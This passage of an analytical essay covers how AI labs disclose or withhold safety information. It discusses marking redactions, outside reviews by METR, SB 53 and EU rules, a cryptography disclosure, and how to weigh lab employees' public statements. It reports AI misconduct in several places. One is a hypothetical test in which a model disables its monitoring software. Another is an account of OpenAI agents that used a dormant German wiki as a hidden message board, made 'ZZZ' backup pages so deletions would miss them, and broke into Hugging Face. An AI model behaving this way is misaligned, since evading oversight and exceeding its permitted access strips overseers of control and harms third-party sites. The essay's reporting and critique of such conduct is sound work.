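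He learns from the notice that there was a twelfth test, that it went worse than the others, and that the lab still considers the risk low, but not how the model switched off the software. He can disagree with the lab's rating or ask METR about it.

The reader also learns from the notices that nothing was cut elsewhere, provided the lab marks every cut. If a 200-page report contains nine notices, he has nine gaps to worry about. With only a disclaimer, he would have to wonder about all 200 pages. If he discovers one unmarked omission, he can no longer rely on the pages without notices.

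Labs have a reason to avoid including a notice that something was left out, since people found documents about a plane crash less reassuring when part of the text seemed to be blacked out. A hacker who reads the notice may also start looking for flaws in monitoring software. The lab could write only "We have removed one result", which reveals little if it marks harmless cuts too. If four of the 20 cuts it marks in a year hide bad results, there is a 20% chance that any one of them does. But someone deciding whether to use the model needs to know if the result was bad, so the notice should say whether the result counts against the model and stay vague about the flaw.

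OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) was an early example of an announced omission. OpenAI wrote that it was withholding further details about the model's architecture, size, hardware, training data and training method because of competition and safety. Readers could learn more from that list than from a general disclaimer. But OpenAI gave the same two reasons for every item, so readers could not tell which details it thought were dangerous and which it was keeping from competitors.

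### What to put in a notice

A useful notice describes what kind of information is missing and how much. For example, the lab could write "one test result" or "two pages of laboratory instructions" without revealing the content. The onion test is a good check, because a reader who later saw the missing passage shouldn't be shocked by the kind of information it contained.

The notice should also give the reason for that particular cut. If the reason is temporary, such as a software flaw that somebody is fixing, the lab can name a date to reconsider the cut.

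Readers most need to know whether the missing text supports the lab's conclusion or counts against it and, if it supports it, how much of the argument is left without it. In its 2025 pilot report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage, Anthropic made clear which of its beliefs depended on redacted evidence, so a sceptical reader could set those beliefs aside and judge whether the rest was persuasive.

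Finally, the lab should name whoever has read the full text, and explain whether they could ask questions and whether the lab could change what they wrote. In a "Note on independence" in its report on GPT-5, METR explained that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Sato then listed in a LessWrong comment what METR had cut: the longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of an "assurance checklist", and some background on an interim report it had sent OpenAI. He added that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

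Sato's list describes the kind of information that was cut and how it bears on the conclusion, but it doesn't give a reason for each cut. Someone who read only the report would have missed the list. Sato thought OpenAI's review was reasonable for a public report that METR didn't intend as a formal check on the company. If governments or customers relied on such a report as a formal check, the company's power to approve it would be much harder to defend.

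### Outsiders who read the full text

Readers can't check a redaction notice against text they can't see, so someone else has to do it for them. For the pilot report, Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without the redactions. METR (2025) describes receiving further unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation. METR also interviewed an Anthropic employee to verify many of the company's claims, and commented publicly on Anthropic's redaction decisions.

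Anthropic shared an unredacted report again in early 2026, this time on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of it, dated 11 February and 3 March, and published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed. In the later review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

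METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) gives an example of what a reviewer can see that the public can't. For an earlier review, METR read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tries to point out wherever its own conclusions depend on evidence the public can't see, a kind of notice that reviewers need to give as much as labs do.

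A reviewer with this access can tell readers that a lab is right but hasn't shown it. METR (2026) did so in May, when it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk of models automating AI research but found the published evidence inadequate. Readers who would otherwise have had to trust Anthropic or reject its conclusion for lack of evidence could rely on METR instead, although they still couldn't check the evidence themselves.

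Readers also need to notice how much of a report the reviewer examined. METR lists two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, published in October and November. One covers the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, and the other covers the section on automated research. Neither title indicates that METR checked the rest of the report.

A lab can also say how thoroughly it checked something itself. In a risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters for biological weapons had been off during 133 million chats by contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had written in those chats, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from exercises in which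 people deliberately tried to make a model misbehave.

Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. If Anthropic had written "We reviewed the transcripts and found no clear misuse", many readers would have assumed that people read far more of them. Readers can see from the figures that Anthropic's reassurance about most of the flagged transcripts depends on who wrote them, not on anyone having read them.

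Outsiders have examined OpenAI's work too, but the OpenAI reviews on METR's list test whether a model or a safeguard works. None examines whether OpenAI was right to leave something out of a safety report. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. In a project published in October 2026, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own models and found several new vulnerabilities.

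The list doesn't include a review of a Google DeepMind safety report either, although Google gave METR access to internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report*. Readers have sometimes had to notice for themselves that a whole Google report was missing. The company opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its model card, a short safety report, about three weeks later. Google could have said in one sentence on the launch page that the card was still to come.

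### What the law requires

California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring notices of omissions. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and developers must publish a report with each new frontier model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers may redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The Act also allows redactions for public safety or to comply with other laws.

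A developer that redacts one of these documents must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. This means stating what kind of information was removed and why. The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years, but it doesn't have to show the removed text to anyone outside or explain how that text bears on the developer's conclusions. The largest developers must state how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model's catastrophic risks, but they don't have to state who read the redacted passages.

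The rule also applies only to what a developer cuts from a document, so if the lab in the example never wrote up its twelfth test, it would have nothing to redact. But SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. "In 11 sabotage tests, the model never interfered with its monitoring" could well violate that prohibition if the twelfth test mattered enough. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation by one of the largest developers. The law firm ZwillGen therefore warns companies against misleading disclosures and against redacting so much that a disclosure no longer serves its purpose.

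The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to publish their safety protocols with "appropriate redactions", for reasons such as public safety, trade secrets and privacy. State officials could ask for a copy with only the redactions required by federal law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the bill for also requiring companies to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

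The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, separates the two audiences more clearly. Companies that sign it give the EU's AI Office their full report on a model's risks, cutting only what national security law requires them to cut. If the public needs to see something, they publish a summary, and may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to mark each removal. Unlike Californian readers, then, European readers can't expect to see where the cuts are, but they can expect that an official has access to the full report. A lab that wanted to be believed could give officials the full report and also mark the cuts in the public version.

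### The German wiki

These rules don't help much if a company decides that an incident doesn't belong in any of its reports. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI took over a wiki, and the public learned about it from people other than OpenAI.

According to Willison's timeline, the agents made test posts on another wiki on 11 May, and on 24 May began posting lists of links on DseWiki, a largely dormant German site for programmers that anyone could edit. A moderator cleaned up on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, using the site as a message board. When they noticed somebody was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ". The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst in early July.

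Later in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's published account of the break-in didn't mention the wiki. In late August, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher, found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised behaviour by AI agents. They gave their report to Reuters. Paganini (2026) writes in *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure* that OpenAI acknowledged the wiki incident only after Reuters published the story.

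Reports differ on how long OpenAI had known about the wiki. Paganini quotes Reuters as saying that officials learned of it "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. A few days later, Satter and Seetharaman wrote in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that the company had kept the agents' activity on such sites quiet "for months". Willison presumes that the edits stopped on 22 June because OpenAI shut the agents down. If staff did this because of the wiki, they had known about it for more than two months by September, but they could have stopped the agents for another reason, without knowing what was on the site.

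OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the company had disclosed relevant incidents, and that the wiki activity wouldn't have appeared in a report on the Hugging Face incident because the two were unrelated. tbreak adds that OpenAI disputed the word "hacking" and denied that its lawyers had discouraged a wider investigation. Leaving unrelated activity out of the Hugging Face report is reasonable, but there was no other report in which the wiki activity would have appeared, so readers had no reason to suspect a second incident.

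OpenAI could have added two sentences: "This report covers only the Hugging Face intrusion. We have found other unauthorised activity by our agents and are still investigating it." That would have kept the wiki's name private and given the company time to investigate. When the news came out in September, readers would already have known that the report had left something out.

The incident was evidence that OpenAI's agents could get around their restrictions and organise themselves where nobody was watching, which is what people read safety reports to find out. The company may have thought it was too minor to mention, and Satter and Seetharaman write that the behaviour falls short of hacking and is in some ways closer to spam. But investigators soon found more than ten other sites, and by early October, according to Nolan, OpenAI had alerted over 100 organisations to "misaligned agent activity".

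Nolan also writes that OpenAI has conceded it needs clearer standards for disclosing incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether the case proved that disclosure should be mandatory. SB 53 already requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. But these mostly involve death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Thousands of edits to a dormant wiki might not qualify, and the state doesn't have to publish the reports it receives.

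### A secret that shrank within a week

Anthropic and OpenAI did much better than silence when they disclosed weaknesses in widely used cryptography on 5 December. They said what kind of information they had (weaknesses in the underlying mathematics), how it affected the public (no immediate threat) and who else knew (the US government). They also said they had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when". They didn't name the algorithms, describe how serious the weaknesses were, or say when they might publish more. But by then, outsiders had worked out a good deal from what others had declared safe.

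Three families of cryptography matter here. RSA is an old system that many websites and banks still use. Elliptic-curve systems do similar jobs with shorter keys. The most common curves, P-256 and Curve25519, both use 256-bit keys. The new post-quantum standards, mostly based on mathematical structures called lattices, are meant to resist future quantum computers.

In its 2 December announcement, the NSA told operators of sensitive American government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, without saying what the AI companies had found. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Prince* that the agency told operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, and for several other old methods. It still accepted RSA and P-384 as a stopgap.

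The same day, the cryptographer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He inferred this from the NSA leaving them off its list of acceptable stopgaps while still recommending the post-quantum standards. He also reasoned that the attack ran on ordinary computers, because the news came from AI companies and nobody had announced a breakthrough in building quantum computers.

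Another cryptographer, Nadim Kobeissi, replied that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its approved list a decade earlier, so leaving it out again was weak evidence. This is a good objection, but Valsorda had other clues. For example, the NSA had reversed its earlier advice and allowed operators to combine old and new methods, which suggested it was in a hurry.

Further reassurance came on 3 December, when the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the research had not broken RSA-2048 (bloomingbit, *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*, 2026). On 5 December the companies confirmed that the post-quantum standards were unaffected and that the weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices.

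Each reassurance makes the remaining possibilities more likely. The table starts with invented estimates of which system the weakness affects. It assumes that the weakness affects only one system and that every reassurance is reliable. It doesn't follow the order in which the news came out.

| What an outsider has learned | RSA | 256-bit curves | Larger curves | Post-quantum | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
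| There is a weakness somewhere | 30% | 30% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Post-quantum standards are safe | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0% | 12.5% |
| RSA is safe | 0% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Larger curves are safe | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

The estimate for 256-bit curves rises from 30% to 75% even though nobody has said anything about them. The actual evidence was less clear. Saying that RSA-2048 is "not broken" is a weaker claim than saying it is "safe", because an attack might make it easier to break without making it practical to break.

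Some people also said more than they needed to. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who wrote on 3 December that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken and other things were safe for now. The same post notes that Google plans for its Chrome browser to stop trusting website certification authorities' P-256 keys in March 2027. On 7 December, *The New York Times* reported that the weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) says the newspaper's sources said that Anthropic had known since at least October and that OpenAI had replicated the finding in November. Two days before that newspaper report, the companies had said they were not publishing exact discovery timelines.

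A broader warning would have protected the secret better. On 2 December, Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, told people to assume both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him admitting that he had been briefed and couldn't give all the details yet. Anyone who followed his advice would have replaced the weak system without learning which one it was. The next day, the report about RSA-2048 disclosed it.

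But broad warnings also frighten people. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages in which Bitcoin plunged and even experts struggled to judge the threat. An American official felt the need to say, "Bank accounts are not being drained." Vagueness leaves room for speculation too. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) took the NSA's confidence in larger curves as a sign that it had known about the weakness for years. That is possible, but nobody has shown it.

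A lab in this position should decide at the start which reassurances it and its partners will give, and work out what someone could infer from them together. It can probably keep an attack secret for a while, but not the name of the affected system, because defenders have to know what to replace. Naming the system would help attackers decide where to point their own AI models, but those skilled enough to find the weakness could read Valsorda's post on 2 December. After that, the companies were mainly keeping the name from people like hospital IT administrators, who don't read cryptographers' blogs and have to decide which systems to replace first.

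## When a lab employee speaks, whose view is it?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in a post on X that had more than 115 million views by the next day. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" this decade. Two colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where Coxon had also worked, immediately responded to a request for comment. Readers had to decide whether the three were speaking for their company, for their profession or only for themselves.

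### One sentence in several voices

Suppose the guest asks the researcher at the dinner whether AI could wipe out humanity, and she puts the chance at more than 10% within ten years. She could be stating her lab's position, reporting what people there believe, or giving her own opinion. If she says it is the lab's position, she is wrong unless someone with the authority to do so has adopted it. If she says her colleagues believe it, she is wrong if they don't, however dangerous AI turns out to be. If she gives it only as her own opinion, the guest can doubt her judgement, but her statement about what she believes is false only if she is lying.

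| What she says | What the guest can infer |
|---|---|
| "I think it's more than 10%." | She believes it. Her colleagues may not. |
| "Most of my team think it's more than 10%." | She has some idea of what they believe. She may disagree with them. |
| "We think it's more than 10%." | Other people believe it too, but she could mean her team, her company or the whole field. |
| "I think it's more than 10%, but my views are my own." | She believes it and isn't speaking for the lab, which may or may not agree. |
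| "The company's position is that it's more than 10%." | Somebody senior approved the figure. She may privately disagree. |

The disclaimer "My views are my own" can mislead people. Suppose a lab employee gives a listener her estimate with that disclaimer, and every executive at the lab had told her the same figure last week. The listener would probably take her for a lone dissenter. She would do better to say, "That's my view, and I can't tell you what anyone else at the lab thinks."

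Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, used several of these voices in one short reply to Coxon, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He first reported a group's belief: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He then gave his own estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a plan for ensuring that AI much smarter than people pursues the goals its developers intend. That "we" could mean Anthropic, in which case he was revealing something about his employer, or everyone in the field, in which case he was repeating what many researchers say.

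Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, said he was posting in a personal capacity. He then wrote that "AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction". His disclaimer made clear that Anthropic hadn't approved this claim, but it didn't help readers judge whether he was right about what other developers believe.

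Some coverage soon dropped these distinctions. An AI-generated summary above The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) attributes to Anthropic itself an admission that it lacks a clear plan to control superintelligent AI. The writer Cal Newport headlined an essay about the employees' posts "Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people". tbreak was more careful, noting that the estimates were personal and that it had found no Anthropic forecast with the same probability. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that Hubinger had also called the risk from existing models "low".

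According to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*, Anthropic itself acknowledged existential risks in the prospectus for its share sale that autumn. Investors can sue a company over a misleading prospectus, so this is good evidence of what Anthropic is prepared to stand behind. But because lawyers include remote risks as well as probable ones, it is poor evidence of how likely Anthropic's executives think extinction is.

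### What a disclaimer can't do

An employee can say she isn't speaking for her company, but her listeners will still have her job in mind. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* called Hubinger "a serving executive" and treated his post as news about his employer. This was partly a mistake, because leading a research team doesn't give him the authority to set Anthropic's position. But readers were right to give his opinion more weight than a stranger's, because someone in his job has probably seen unreleased models and heard what senior colleagues say about them.

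A disclaimer also doesn't help a listener work out what the opinion is based on. If the researcher at the dinner says "more than 10%", she might be relying on public arguments or on a test result she has to keep secret. The guest should react much more strongly to the secret result, but the researcher would use the same words in both cases.

There is some reason to think that public arguments would be enough in Hubinger's case. Nolan mentions a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question specified losing control of AI. Joe Benton, who had worked under Hubinger, left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's post. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton writes that Hubinger "means it" and has worked on these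 problems for almost a decade. A former subordinate isn't impartial, but he is better placed than most to know whether Hubinger was sincere.

If the researcher says "Nothing secret has changed my mind" whenever it is true, people will notice when she stops. It would be safer for her to always give the estimate that published evidence supports, and to explain that she is doing so. The guest would lose whatever her private knowledge could have added, but he could check her reasons.

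Hubinger has taken a similar precaution. Writing on LessWrong as evhub, he invited suggestions and criticism about Anthropic and promised to read all of it, but warned that he probably wouldn't reply, "to avoid revealing anything private". Because he said this in advance and applied it to every comment, nobody could take his silence as a sign that a particular criticism was right.

### Why the employees people hear are not typical

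In her comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Beth Barnes of METR named three restraints on critics that she thought mattered more than non-disparagement clauses. Confidentiality silences critics whose evidence comes from inside the lab, who are often the best informed. The lab's informal power deters people who need its goodwill. Barnes's examples range from a lab being "a bit less excited to collaborate on research" to firing a critic's colleagues or lying to other staff about the critic's conduct. The wish to stay neutral discourages evaluators and researchers whose judgement outsiders might trust most from speaking out. The remaining public critics are more likely to rely on public facts, have little to lose, or feel strongly enough to speak anyway.

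Star researchers can also say things that others can't. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that labs have offered the most sought-after scientists pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that "largely freewheeling policies" let researchers praise their own work, attack rivals and argue about AI on X. A company will hesitate to punish someone it can't replace, but a junior engineer may not feel protected by the same policy.

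Companies control interviews more tightly than posts. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind said in an online discussion that large companies tend to approve interviews only for staff they trust not to produce an embarrassing headline, and that their communications departments often require the right to edit a podcast. He thought an employee who said too much would probably lose permission to give interviews rather than her job, though she might be fired if she kept giving them after the company told her to stop. Podcast listeners are therefore often hearing a safety researcher whom the company approved, in a recording it had the right to edit.

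Labs can filter research papers in a similar way. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish work on the risks of very capable AI, and that the communications and lobbying departments had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, and outsiders can't count papers that were never published.

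An invented example shows how much such filters can distort what the public hears. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 employees think it is reckless and the other 700 think it is careful. If 5% of the critics and 1% of the supporters say so in public, people will hear from 15 critics and seven supporters, and may conclude that about two-thirds of the staff are worried. If managers discourage criticism and encourage good news, so that 1% of the critics and 3% of the supporters speak, people will hear from three critics and 21 supporters, and may conclude that about an eighth of the staff are worried, although the actual share is still 30%.

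Coxon thinks the filters make lab staff sound calmer than they are. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Benton says many of his former colleagues are "terrified", and Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." All three know these people, but they are alarmed themselves, and people may admit fear more readily to someone who shares it.

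According to Fortune (2026), over 1,100 people who work at the leading AI labs signed a public letter in July 2026 that urged the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders were among them. The letter is much better evidence of widespread concern than three people's impressions. But someone could sign it without thinking that extinction was likely, and those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid or never got round to it. An outsider could learn more from an anonymous survey of everyone at a lab, including the people who never post.

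### What people say when they leave

Someone who resigns no longer has to worry about keeping the job, but it helps to know what they could see while they were there. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he left two months before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This is a good answer to critics who think AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful, though he still owned equity in OpenAI.

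He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would make it cut corners later. His resignation post had said of OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly". The two statements are consistent if he thinks joining the race is itself irresponsible, but anyone who read the post as an eyewitness account of misconduct at Anthropic would have misunderstood it. Curi's later summary, that he "publicly blasted the company's safety practices", could easily leave readers thinking he had witnessed such misconduct.

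David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). On 3 October he announced in *The Atlantic* that he had resigned, and argued that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach that "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He wanted safeguards as strict as those at nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

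After years of writing about safety in OpenAI's voice, Robinson was now writing in his own. He could consistently have thought that every report was accurate and that the culture was broken, because a table of test results doesn't show how rushed the testers were. But readers who had trusted the reports partly because a conscientious person wrote them now knew that he thought the company was careless. They couldn't have learned that from the reports, which OpenAI published as its own account.

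Some people who leave a lab give outsiders little to assess. In February 2026, Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* described two resignations in the same week. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, warned in a letter that "the world is in peril" but didn't give a specific reason for leaving. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and wrote in *The New York Times* that she had deep reservations about its advertising plans and about ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. Readers could look at OpenAI's advertising and decide whether they agreed with Hitzig, but they could only guess whether Sharma knew of a particular danger or was unhappy about the direction of the world.

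### Pressure from people who stay

Staff who disagree with a lab can also try to change its position. Curi reported on 2 October that a small group of elite researchers was challenging executives at OpenAI and other labs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. It had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said the speed at which its technology is advancing ultimately drives the company's policy.

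If the researchers have this much influence, an employee's personal view sometimes predicts the company's. A senator who heard several leading OpenAI scientists call for audits in the spring might reasonably have expected the company to support audits by the autumn, whatever its lobbyists were saying. The same influence makes the official position less dependable. Policymakers complained to Curi that AI companies oppose a proposal at one point and support it at another, and a source close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. A White House official disagreed, calling the company an incredible partner.

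Curi took OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers as a sign that its tolerance for dissent had limits, though the company denied firing them for speaking out.

### Letting staff correct the company

Paul Christiano proposed in a 2018 post called "Honest organizations" a way for staff to correct a company's statements. As Barnes describes it in her comment, a lab would mark certain public statements, which Christiano calls "underlined statements", and any employee could anonymously add a caveat or contradiction that the public would see beside the statement. Barnes likes the idea and thinks it would suit promises to pause development of a model at a given capability level until certain protections are in place.

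Such promises need watching because labs can drop them. According to a caption in The Straits Times, Anthropic has removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it couldn't control their risks. If staff knew that managers were thinking of dropping a marked promise, they could warn the public while it was still in force.

The system's value would depend on who could comment. Suppose a lab promises to pause work on any model that can copy itself to outside computers, and 50 employees know whether it is keeping the promise. If the lab is breaking the promise, each employee independently has a 10% chance of adding a caveat, so the chance of at least one caveat is over 99%. If the lab is keeping it, each independently has a 0.2% chance of adding a false caveat out of confusion or spite, so the chance of at least one is about 10%. An outsider who initially saw a 10% chance that the lab was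 breaking its promise should raise that estimate to about 54% if a caveat appears, and lower it to under 0.1% if none does.

If all 2,000 employees could comment, and each was equally likely to add a false caveat, at least one would almost certainly appear even if the lab was keeping its promise, so a single caveat would be almost no evidence that the lab had broken it. Allowing only the 50 who know to comment solves this but makes the writer easier to identify. If there is also a one-in-five chance that none of the 50 trusts the lab to keep them anonymous, the absence of caveats should lower the outsider's suspicion only to about 2.4%. An outside organisation could help with both problems by checking who was entitled to comment without telling the lab who had done so.

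Caveats could also reveal secrets, but a lab allowed to delete confidential details could delete embarrassing ones too. One solution is to let staff choose from fixed phrases, such as "I work on this, and I think the statement would mislead readers". That would reveal little about the model and still give a regulator a reason to ask questions. No lab appears to have tried any version of the scheme.

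### Whether to leave or stay

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, wants safety-minded staff to leave the big AI labs. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October 2026, he argues that safety work at the labs isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of shipping the next model. He admits that he once played down the dangers because he needed to believe that the work he loved was harmless. People with well-paid lab jobs are tempted to do the same. Bengio has an interest too, since LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, is looking for people like those he addresses.

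He concedes that there are "real reasons to continue", chiefly that lab employees have far more information and resources than the public. That information also matters to everyone else. Suppose 40 worried employees at a lab would each have a 10% chance of reporting a serious danger to a regulator. The chance that at least one would report it is about 99%, but it falls to about 65% if 30 of them take Bengio's advice and leave. Those who left could speak more freely, but within a year most of what they knew would concern old models.

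The DeepMind researcher who described the rules on interviews gives another argument for staying. He thinks he does more good through his research and by persuading colleagues to use safer methods than he could by speaking out, and that publicity is a small part of his work. A restrictive media policy doesn't convince him that the company is dangerous, because different people approve interviews and decide how to train a model. He worries that senior managers will stop listening to safety researchers if they get a reputation as troublemakers, so he would rather circulate a blunt memo inside the company. He admits that people who watch his interviews may wrongly assume he is saying everything he thinks, which he regards as a real drawback but one worth accepting.

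A critic replied that too much is lost when researchers leave unsaid their opinion that the whole race is insane and ought to stop. Audiences hear a cheerful scientist discussing his methods and conclude that somebody has the problem under control. The critic wanted researchers to mention briefly in each interview that they would prefer the world to stop the race, and to consider leaving if their company wouldn't allow even that. He didn't want them to spend every interview attacking their employers.

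Someone who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind sided with the critic. They remembered being afraid to speak publicly at OpenAI, even when they didn't much mind whether they stayed, and often couldn't say what specifically they feared. They suggested looking for things worth saying that a company couldn't punish without looking unjust. Hubinger's post may be an example, because if Anthropic had fired him for it, many more people would have believed Coxon.

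A researcher who stays can at least avoid implying that she is speaking freely. She could begin an interview by saying, "My employer approved this conversation and can ask for cuts. These are my own opinions, but not all of them." The audience wouldn't learn what she had left out, but they would know not to treat her silence about the race as approval. If the communications department cut those two sentences as well, she would have a good reason to turn down the interview.
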